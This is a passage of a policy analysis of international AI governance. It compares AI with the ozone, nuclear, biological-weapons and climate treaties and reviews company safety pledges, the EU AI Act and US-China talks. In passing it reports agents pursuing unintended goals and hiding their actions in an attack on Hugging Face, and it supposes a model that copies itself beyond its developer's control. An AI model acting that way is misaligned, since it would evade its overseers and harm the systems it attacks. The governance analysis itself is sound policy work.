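The last row shows why the IPCC's timetable would not work for AI, although it is not a prediction, since such a trend is unlikely to last seven years. The UN panel's next annual report is due for a meeting in May 2027, ten months after the first, so the gap between them will be slightly shorter than the yearly figures assume. The International AI Safety Report's research was already two months old on publication, so just before a new edition comes out, its readers rely on evidence that is about 14 months old. Task length would have grown between 4 and 11 times in that period.

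Actual results have improved at least this fast. In May, METR's 80% time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about six times as long as the half-hour tasks that Bengio and colleagues had described in February, though the two estimates may not define reliability in the same way. The 88% score on FrontierMath in the UN panel's July report covers only the test's first three tiers. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the fourth and hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), so AI was closer to solving the whole test than the July report indicated.

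The panel's description of who owns the chips and its list of what researchers do not know go out of date more slowly than test scores, and will probably still be fairly accurate next summer. A minister can keep using those chapters but should look up any test score again before quoting it.

Both bodies publish between their annual editions to keep up. The International AI Safety Report team released an update in October 2025, nine months after the report's first edition. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) quotes the writers as saying that the field was moving "far too fast" for one annual report to capture. A single update halfway through the year would reduce the growth between publications to at most 2.8 times, but the writers would have to repeat much of their reviewing.

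The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can publish thematic briefs on single topics. Its first, on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, came out on 21 September 2026, ten weeks after the attack. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says that three conditions for losing control of AI had come together in a real system: a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it to. The panel's simplest explanation is that people neglected basic computer security. It worries more that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they are doing. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not find the uncertainty reassuring.

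Ten weeks is fast for 40 people in 37 countries, and the brief reached governments while they were still deciding how to respond. But the speed meant less checking. The panel published an unedited version, and Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. A faster brief would have been worse in this case, because the reports that corrected OpenAI's first account came out only on 26 August. If the panel had published in July, it would have repeated the mistake with the UN's authority.

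Briefs therefore work well for single events once the main facts are known, but less well for the steady growth in capabilities, which offers no obvious moment to publish one. To track that growth, the panel could keep a public page of test results, each with its date, success rate and source. A few members could update it every month, since test scores do not require negotiation among all 40. The full panel could then use the annual report for judgements that take longer, such as what the scores mean for people's safety and which of the seven gaps have begun to close.

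## What earlier treaties show

Most AI agreements are too new to have a record, but treaties on weapons, pollution and trade have existed for decades, so researchers can compare what governments promised with what they did.

### How well treaties work on average

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest comparison of treaties. It screened 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects statistically. Only about 82 of these, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail to combine. More than 250,000 treaties exist, and *Lessons for COP30*, from the environmental news site Earth.Org, wrongly gives that figure as the number analysed.

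Treaties on trade and finance mostly did what governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm. Joining the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit, because they face few consequences for breaking them.

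Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only treaty design feature associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no detectable difference. According to its protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, Hoffman's team planned to compare treaties by policy field and enforcement before it had any results, so the finding is unlikely to come from trying many comparisons until one worked. This is a problem for AI policy because reporting and transparency are the easiest things to agree on. But nobody can punish a violation without detecting it, so the finding is a reason to add penalties to oversight rather than drop it.

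Treaties negotiated by a few countries also did better than those with many parties. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier puts the favourable size at fewer than about five countries. This is mildly encouraging for an agreement among the few countries that can build frontier models. But they face a trade-off if they want others to join later. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues expect countries to be less likely to join a treaty with specific obligations, monitoring and enforcement, and more likely to join one that offers financial assistance.

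### Why the averages can mislead

Countries choose which treaties to join. If only governments that have already given up torture sign a treaty against it, its members will torture less than other countries even if the treaty changes nothing. Von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) raised this problem in a debate about whether a commitment to the International Monetary Fund had stopped governments from restricting certain payments abroad. Simmons and Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can both attract well-behaved countries and constrain them.

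Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, used a kind of placebo test to measure how serious the problem is. They took 94 statistical analyses of matters that have little to do with trade, such as torture and literacy, and added membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) or its predecessor as a possible cause. Membership had a statistically significant effect in about 34% of them, compared with the 10% or so expected by chance. Joining a treaty on trade in endangered species also appeared to cut infant mortality by 8.1%.

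These results cast doubt on one of the more favourable findings in Hoffman's synthesis, that the WTO's predecessor reduced child labour. Selection usually makes treaties look better than they are, so it can't easily explain why so many seem to do nothing. It could explain the finding about enforcement, because a government that intends to cheat will avoid treaties with penalties. Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* reports that effects were much smaller when measured from ratification instead of signing, and absent when measured from entry into force. Hoffman attributes this to the attention and social pressure around negotiations, but selection could also explain it, because governments may sign once they have already decided to change.

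Comparing members with non-members can also hide a success. Every country has now joined the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, so no non-members remain for comparison. The averages are a good reason to expect little from an AI treaty that nobody enforces, but they are not much help in judging a particular proposal. How individual treaties succeeded or failed is more useful for that.

### Ozone: an agreement before the science was settled

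In 1974, two chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. DeSombre notes in *The experience of the Montreal Protocol* that negotiations began when scientists were uncertain whether any damage had occurred, let alone how much. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, researchers still disagreed about whether CFCs or unusual air currents had caused the hole. Research flights that ended that month provided the strongest evidence that CFCs were responsible, but the results came out after the signing.

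Governments acted on a plausible chemical mechanism and models that predicted a gradual loss of ozone, without waiting for an explanation of the ozone hole.

The first agreement was fairly modest. Richer countries promised to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s, while developing countries had ten more years. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. They also agreed to review the science at least every four years, starting in 1990, and a large enough majority could tighten the limits for everyone without a new round of ratification. In 1990 the members decided to phase out CFCs by 2000 and set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs. Two years later they moved the richer countries' deadline from 2000 to 1996.

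Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report their own production and trade of CFCs, but scientists can also measure CFCs in the air. In 2018, researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again. Detecting the violation took about six years but did not require China's permission.

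Countries have phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*. This was easier because the largest producers could sell the replacements. Gareau's (2010) *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* calls the Montreal Protocol a "best-case scenario" for them. The phase-out of methyl bromide, a pesticide that American strawberry growers found hard to replace, was much slower under the same treaty. Because the institutions were the same in both cases, this is fairly good evidence that the economics mattered a great deal.

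### Nuclear safeguards: inspections and what they missed

After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, no government doubted what nuclear weapons could do. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites President Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban Missile Crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war. Finke thinks governments were so convinced of the danger that they accepted inspections they might otherwise have considered too expensive or intrusive.

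Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members without nuclear weapons are not diverting material from civilian use. For the treaty's first two decades, IAEA inspectors mostly compared a government's records with the material at sites it had declared.

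Iraq was a member and accepted these inspections. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with much stronger powers discovered that it had run a secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a nuclear complex that the IAEA visited regularly. Iraq had not declared the material involved, and the IAEA's inspectors had checked only declared material.

In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, under which countries give the agency more information and let its inspectors into more places, sometimes at short notice. Inspectors can also take swabs and test them for traces of undeclared nuclear work. The protocol is voluntary, and more than 140 countries have accepted it.

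Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today, nine do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves some of the credit, but so do American promises to defend allies and the cost of building a bomb. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. Finke notes that the UN does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea still has its weapons.

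### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

When the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, both superpowers knew that disease could be made into a weapon. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and considered biological ones unreliable. The convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

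The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. In 1989, a senior scientist defected and described the programme to the British. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

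Negotiators spent six years on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. The US government argued that inspections would not catch countries that cheated and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. AI companies and governments could raise the same objections.

Most countries seem to have complied with the convention, but few ever wanted biological weapons, so their compliance may be another case of selection. The ban was least effective in the most important case, that of a large military power that wanted the weapons and could hide them.

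### Climate: shared evidence and slow action

Governments knew more about climate change when they signed the main treaties than they had known about the ozone hole in 1987. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and governments adopted a framework convention two years later. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries promised to cut their emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew when it was on course to miss its target. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target and reports its progress, with no penalty for missing it. In January 2025, the United States gave notice that it was leaving that agreement too (Zaelke, 2026, *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice*).

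Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990. They might have been higher still without the climate treaties, and cheaper solar panels and batteries have improved the outlook. But the contrast with ozone is large. Weak science does not explain it, and neither does secret cheating, because outsiders can estimate most countries' fossil-fuel emissions fairly well from their fuel use.

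Cass Sunstein, the critic of strong precaution, has argued that the difference came mainly from costs and benefits to the United States. Protecting the ozone layer cost so little compared with the skin cancers it was expected to prevent that the country would have gained even by acting alone, while Kyoto looked expensive and likely to bring it little benefit. In the two-state game, the United States would resemble a state that tests whatever its rival does in the ozone case, and one that prefers to rush in the climate case. Magraw (2008) replied that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully be applied to climate change, and that Sunstein had underestimated how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion and how many more measures it requires. That last point fits well with Sunstein's explanation, because replacing a few chemicals costs much less than changing how the world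 produces energy.

### Comparing the four cases with AI

AI does not fit any of these cases closely, but it shares some features with each.

| | Ozone | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Climate | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | A small number of chemical companies | States with large plants and rare material | Any state with good laboratories | Almost everyone | Few developers, but many possible copiers |
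| Substitutes | Available within a few years | Alliances and conventional weapons | Other weapons | Good for electricity, poorer for some industries | Good for some dangerous abilities, poor for general capability |
| Visibility of violations | High, with a delay | Fairly high with inspectors | Low | High | Higher for large data centres than for software |
| Main costs of compliance | Producers and users of a few chemicals | States that give up a weapon | Armed forces | Whole economies | Developers, and people who lose useful products |
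| Control | Mostly private | Mostly state | Mostly state | Mixed | Mostly private |

AI looks relatively easy to control because so few companies make advanced chips, which governments can count and restrict much as they do uranium. But unlike stolen uranium, a model's stolen weights can be copied any number of times. A limit on chips could therefore slow the training of new models, but it would not recall any that are already public. It would also become less effective if developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing power.

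Whether substitutes are available depends on what an agreement would limit. Most customers would hardly notice if a chatbot could not explain how to make a virus more dangerous, so a rule against that ability might resemble the phase-out of CFCs. The most capable general model has no comparable substitute. A company that had to stop building one would lose much of its business, and its customers might miss out on better medicines or cheaper software. A broad limit on capability would therefore face resistance more like the opposition to climate policy, although far fewer companies would have to change what they do.

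Violations of an AI treaty would probably be easier to detect than secret biological weapons work and harder to detect than CFC emissions. A large data centre uses a lot of electricity and is visible to satellites. It is much harder to tell what its chips are doing, and a laboratory-sized project may leave no visible trace. Nobody in Australia noticed the Medicare breach, and treaty partners could not have detected it by measuring the atmosphere, as they can with CFCs.

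One advantage of private control is that a government that wants to keep an AI agreement can inspect and punish its companies, and employees can report them. The Soviet government, by contrast, hid its own biological weapons. The advantage of private control disappears if the military runs the most dangerous projects or if a government would rather not know what its companies are doing. A total ban on AI is also much less attractive than a ban on anthrax bombs, because AI's uses are mostly civilian and the same model may help a hospital, a bank and an army.

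The cases also suggest what a workable agreement might include. The ozone treaty combined limits on trade with non-members, money for poorer members and rules that could tighten quickly. An AI agreement could do something similar with chips and access to useful models. There is less reason to copy only the reporting rules, because climate treaties have had those for years.

### Who defends and who rejects the nuclear analogy

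*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Mauricio Baker, who defends the analogy, argued in 2023 that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as it is for a nuclear one if governments prepare early and concentrate on things like chips. Cullen O'Keefe also defends the analogy, and he named his "Chips for Peace" proposal after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Under his proposal, members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together restrict the supply of chips and other essentials to countries that refuse to join.

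*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives three reasons for using nuclear arms control as the main model for military AI: nuclear weapons and military AI both pose existential dangers, nuclear history has the longest record of hostile superpowers building checks they could trust, and AI researchers already know the basic ideas. The second reason is the strongest. The third makes the comparison convenient but is not evidence that it is accurate.

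Critics think AI and nuclear technology are too different to compare. Hatz cites Klyman and Piliero, who object that AI is a general-purpose technology in which private actors play a large role, and Stewart, who stresses that it is digital and hard to detect. Other works in the review point out that chips are not radioactive, that software changes quickly, and that governments do not agree about the danger of AI the way they did about the bomb after Hiroshima.

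Hatz replies that even a loose analogy can be useful. It can supply concepts, such as deterrence, show which policies would fail for AI, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are fair reasons to study nuclear history, but weaker reasons to copy nuclear institutions. For example, people once seriously proposed international control of all dangerous nuclear work, which shows that such a plan is thinkable, but the plan failed.

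The Baruch Plan's failure may be more instructive than the successes. Under the plan, the United States offered in 1946 to hand its nuclear technology to an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw this as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could badly hurt the other. This is a problem for AI, because in *Racing to the Precipice* evenly matched rivals take the greatest risks. The United States and China could therefore be most willing to negotiate when racing is most dangerous.

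Proposals based on earlier institutions can easily include only their strengths. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) recommends learning from the IAEA, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the WTO and the World Health Organization. It praises the WTO for settling disputes through binding arbitration. But the United States has blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A country that loses a dispute can therefore appeal and leave the ruling unresolved. Anyone who proposes a "WTO for AI" should explain what would happen if a powerful member blocked appointments in the same way.

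### The problem of speed

All four treaties dealt with technologies that changed slowly compared with AI. The IAEA took six years to adopt the Additional Protocol after inspectors found Iraq's programme. At the recent pace of AI progress, a treaty that defines dangerous models by a fixed test score or amount of computing power could be out of date before its members ratified it. The ozone treaty is the better guide because its members first tightened the limits within three years and did not need every parliament to approve each change. An AI agreement would probably need technical reviews every few months, with governments deciding in advance which limits the reviewers could change.

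An AI treaty might also need a way to relax its limits. If researchers found reliable ways to control advanced AI, continuing to restrict it could deprive people of better medicines and higher incomes. Finke looked for precedents in eight sets of treaties, including the nuclear, biological, ozone and climate agreements, and found that none listed conditions under which the whole treaty would end. Their exit rules mainly cover a single country that wants to leave early.

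Finke considers a fixed-term limit on the computing power that members may use to train a model. During that term, a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely raising the limit. Members could then sign before the science is settled, but this postpones the hardest argument. They might disagree with the organisation's experts about how much risk to accept, and companies that expected the limit to end could prepare to race as soon as it did.

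Under Finke's proposal, a country could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke bases the period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months, so that members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started to build one. Most of the 86 international agreements that Finke uses for comparison require longer notice, though the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months. If companies learn to build data centres faster, the notice period would have to change.

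## What governments have agreed on AI, and with what effect

Governments have signed many documents about AI, but few impose any obligations. This table runs roughly from the weakest obligation to the strongest.

| Arrangement | Parties | What they promised | If they break the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (2026) | Open to all 193 UN members | Only to meet and talk | There is nothing to break |
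| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU | To cooperate on the risks of frontier AI | Other signatories may complain |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel (2026) | Two governments | To hold talks and warn each other of serious incidents | The other side may stop too |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 20 AI companies, 16 of them at the start | To publish safety frameworks and hold back models that are too dangerous | Bad publicity |
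| EU AI Act (2024) | 27 member states, and companies that sell AI there | To follow detailed rules on banned uses, high-risk products and general-purpose models | Fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover |

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence and has no body that can impose fines.

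### Declarations

In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed that frontier AI has the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not require them to do anything, but such a declaration can still have an effect if someone then pays for staff to follow it up. The summit that produced it also started the *International AI Safety Report*, and Britain and the United States used the occasion to announce their testing institutes.

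This kind of agreement can also end quickly. About 60 countries, including China, signed the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain did not. In June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of a "pro-growth approach" to AI, as Tanner and colleagues report. They signed it at a summit for Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and rare earths. The G7 updated its Hiroshima reporting framework in May 2026, but none of the nine declarations its leaders adopted a month later mentioned the framework.

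### What companies promised in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies including OpenAI, Google, Zhipu of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain how the company would test whether a model had reached them. Their strongest commitment was not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

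The deadline seems to have led some companies to publish frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs before the Seoul summit. But Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs in early February 2025, days before the Paris summit began, and that timing is hard to explain otherwise.

Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, assessed the quality of twelve of these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

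A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, because the criteria cover much more than the Seoul text does. But one of the most common gaps was that companies did not specify the level of capability at which they would pause development, even though they had promised something close to this in Seoul. The scores also assess only documents, so a company could score well even if its engineers ignored its framework.

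*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring conduct. It scored 16 companies on eight promises that American developers had begun making to the Biden administration in 2023, a year before Seoul. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On the promise to protect model weights from theft, the average was 17%. But the study could count only what companies had made public, and a company with excellent security might have good reasons not to describe it. The low average is therefore better evidence that companies disclose little about their security than that their security is weak.

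Neither study can show how companies would have behaved without the promises. There is better evidence of what happens when a promise becomes hard to keep. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and nobody could penalise it. The Seoul commitments got companies to publish something by a deadline, but there is little sign that they could make a company pause.

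Still, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and California's SB 53 both build on the frameworks, so the law now requires part of what was promised voluntarily at the summit.

### The European Union's binding rules

The EU AI Act applies to any company that sells AI in the EU, wherever it is based. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and imposes duties on products it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Makers of general-purpose models must document them and, for the most capable models, also assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can fine these makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

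It is too early to know whether any of this reduces harm. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, the EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, moving the first of them from August 2026 to December 2027. The act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned.

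So far we can see only how companies responded. Most of the leading Western developers signed the voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with the duties on general-purpose models, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign is still bound by the act, so refusing had less effect on Meta than it might seem. These responses are evidence that the law changes paperwork, and perhaps procedures, but nobody has yet compared accidents or misuse before and after the rules.

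The UN's scientific panel plans a brief on how well governance instruments work, and it listed the lack of evidence on this question as one of seven gaps. The brief will have to rely on the studies available when it is written.

The act also has limits that enforcement cannot fix. It excludes systems that governments use only for military or national security purposes, and it has little power over a developer that sells nothing in Europe.

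### Planning for the day prevention fails

Most of these arrangements try to prevent dangerous models from doing harm. Mengesha argues that they neglect how companies and governments would respond together if a model did harm anyway. Even prevention that works 99% of the time will eventually fail in a system this large, and the people who have to respond would then be talking to each other for the first time.

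Company frameworks contain triggers, such as a test result that obliges the developer to add safeguards. But each trigger covers only one company and one category of danger. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself. Current frameworks have no explicit trigger or procedure for this case. A cloud provider might have to decide whether to shut down its customers' machines without knowing what the developer or the government would do.

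International rules in other fields settle some of this in advance. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. The IAEA has a standard vocabulary for nuclear incidents, which avoids arguments during an emergency about what counts as "serious".

Mengesha proposes a similar device for AI, a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for every scenario that affects them, stating what would trigger action, what they would do, and what staff and money they had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps, such as two organisations that each expect the other to act. Organisations with good plans might get easier access to public computing power or government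 contracts. They could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when the trigger in their plan was met.

The incidents of 2026 fit this diagnosis well. For example, OpenAI reported the Medicare breach to an address meant for tips from the public. A plan agreed in advance would at least have told the company whom to call.

The remedy is less certain. Companies have reasons to keep their plans vague, because a published trigger weakens their bargaining position with regulators and competitors. A badly chosen trigger could also cause so many false alarms that people stopped paying attention. Mengesha suggests that transparency may improve coordination a good deal even without legal commitments, but Hoffman and colleagues found no detectable benefit from transparency rules in treaties, so the bond looks like the more promising half of the proposal.

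It is also unclear who would run a registry across borders. Australia would have gained little from a plan that OpenAI had filed in Washington if no Australian official was allowed to read it.

### The first Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met on 6 and 7 July 2026, has the widest membership of these arrangements. That meeting drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. More than 1,000 companies, universities, civil society groups and other organisations also took part.

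El Salvador's and Estonia's ambassadors to the UN chaired the meeting and wrote the summary. They found agreement on narrowing the gap between countries with and without AI, protecting human rights and children, and cooperating across borders. Many participants wanted poorer countries to be able to develop and govern AI as well as use it. According to CADE, the summary also includes calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills, but these calls do not commit anyone to pay for it.

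At the two-day meeting, António Guterres made more specific requests: a pledge on AI and child safety, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, controls on autonomous weapons, and a target for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. The renewable energy target would be expensive, and the meeting was unlikely to settle it.

The dialogue's future is also undecided. The UN General Assembly has so far mandated only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the scientific panel has a mandate for three years. Some of the experts convened by Tanner and colleagues later in July were fairly positive about the dialogue, because governments of developing countries had a real chance to shape the discussion. Others found it abstract and could not see where it would lead, particularly with a change of leadership coming at the UN.

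The dialogue has had no measurable effect on AI risk, but it would be unfair to expect one from a first meeting. A better test will be whether the New York session produces a commitment on any of these themes, with a budget and a date.

### China's proposals in Shanghai

Ten days after Geneva, China presented its own programme at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) contains the full programme. The statement is the host's account of the meeting, so it does not bind the countries that attended.

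Four of the statement's 15 points are mainly about safety. They call for leading companies to develop frontier models prudently and with guardrails, for clear limits on what AI agents may decide, and for records of what the agents do. They also propose a global emergency mechanism against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI, and repeat that AI must remain under human control. These aims are reasonable, but the statement sets no test, threshold or deadline for any of them.

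Most of the other points are about development. China wants open-source models, training for poorer countries, mutual recognition of technical standards, and international trade rules for AI. It also asks for stable supply chains and fair competition for companies from all countries. That passage reads like a complaint about American restrictions on chip exports, although the statement does not name the United States.

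The new World AI Cooperation Organization would have its headquarters in Shanghai and be open to every country. It would mainly help developing countries build their AI industries and their ability to govern AI. Its stated principles include respect for national sovereignty, which suggests that it will not inspect AI laboratories. It could help governments that need computing power and trained staff, but as described it would do little about a race between frontier developers.

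### The American and Chinese talks

Only the United States and China could slow such a race between them, and they have moved further in the past few months than many people expected. Their officials held only one formal meeting on AI under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (July 2026) described the planned talks as the first of their kind under President Trump.

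Chinese and US teams held dialogues on AI in New York on 20 September, during trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence about AI, which does not describe what they discussed. Four days later, Xi told Trump at the White House that the two countries compete in AI but have "even more reasons to cooperate", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026).

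Late on 25 September, the White House announced a regular US-China dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for the two countries to warn each other of incidents. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said more generally that the leaders had agreed to make good use of dialogue on AI and to work together to prevent the misuse of AI (The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026)).

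People have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Such a channel only helps if both governments answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. The AI channel could fail in the same way, and AI incidents are also harder to recognise than a balloon. If an AI agent attacked a Chinese power company, officials on both sides might spend days working out whether an American model was involved and whether the attack was serious enough to report. Agreeing on two or three examples of a reportable incident would make the channel much more useful, and the governments could do so without revealing secrets.

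On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. He said it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but that nobody should have illusions about their differences (The Straits Times). Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad that Chinese customers can rent. China threatened countermeasures.

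Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, and that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI risks. It does not mention a session of the new dialogue or any rules for the incident channel. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough, and the United States had not yet published its own account of the meeting.

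The most specific result came a day later, when Bessent said on television that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, he said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first version is broader. A ship's defences may have to shoot down a missile within seconds, and the first version would seem to require a person to take part in that decision, while the second would allow the system to fire alone.

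Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention a military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. A firmer precedent dates from November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing. The new understanding would go further if it is real, but for now it is weaker evidence of what China has accepted.

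Bessent is senior enough to get decisions made, and trade talks give the two sides regular reasons to meet. But his role also makes cooperation on AI safety depend on the state of the trade dispute. The current truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who thought the new chip restrictions could strain relations before then. If the truce collapses, officials may cancel a useful meeting about testing for reasons unrelated to testing.

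The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. New technologies are on the agenda, along with deregulation and energy security, according to Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația de a participa la summitul* (2026). Trump has said Xi will come (Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026)). Neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to have confirmed that the summit will produce an agreement on AI.

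### What the main powers want

The American government wants to keep its lead in AI and doubts that the UN should have any authority over the technology. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, represented it in Geneva and spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the lead. Bessent has argued that the lead is also the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks.

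This view has serious arguments behind it. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, so it would give up the most under a common limit. It also has reason to wonder whether a forum of 193 governments could keep up with the technology or resist members who want to weaken a rival. But other countries would have to trust American companies and supervision, and Australia's experience this year is unlikely to have made that easier. American officials are also less opposed to cooperation than Trump's speeches suggest. They have joined a dialogue with China and built a group of 24 signatories to Pax Silica. They object mainly to bodies that could tell the United States what to do.

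China emphasises development, as do many poorer countries, and says the UN should be at the centre of global governance. It voted for the UN panel, but it is also building its own organisation outside the UN, where it will have much more influence. Its officials could reasonably defend this by saying that the UN forum has only one more meeting scheduled. China's calls for prudence would be more convincing if it offered to let outsiders see how its own companies follow them.

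The EU prefers binding rules. Its representative in Geneva, Roberto Viola, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The best argument for the European approach is that companies can't quietly drop a law the way they can drop a pledge. But the EU has only a few frontier developers, so it has less to lose from strict rules than the United States does. Its decision to postpone part of its AI Act also shows that it is under the same competitive pressure it warns about.

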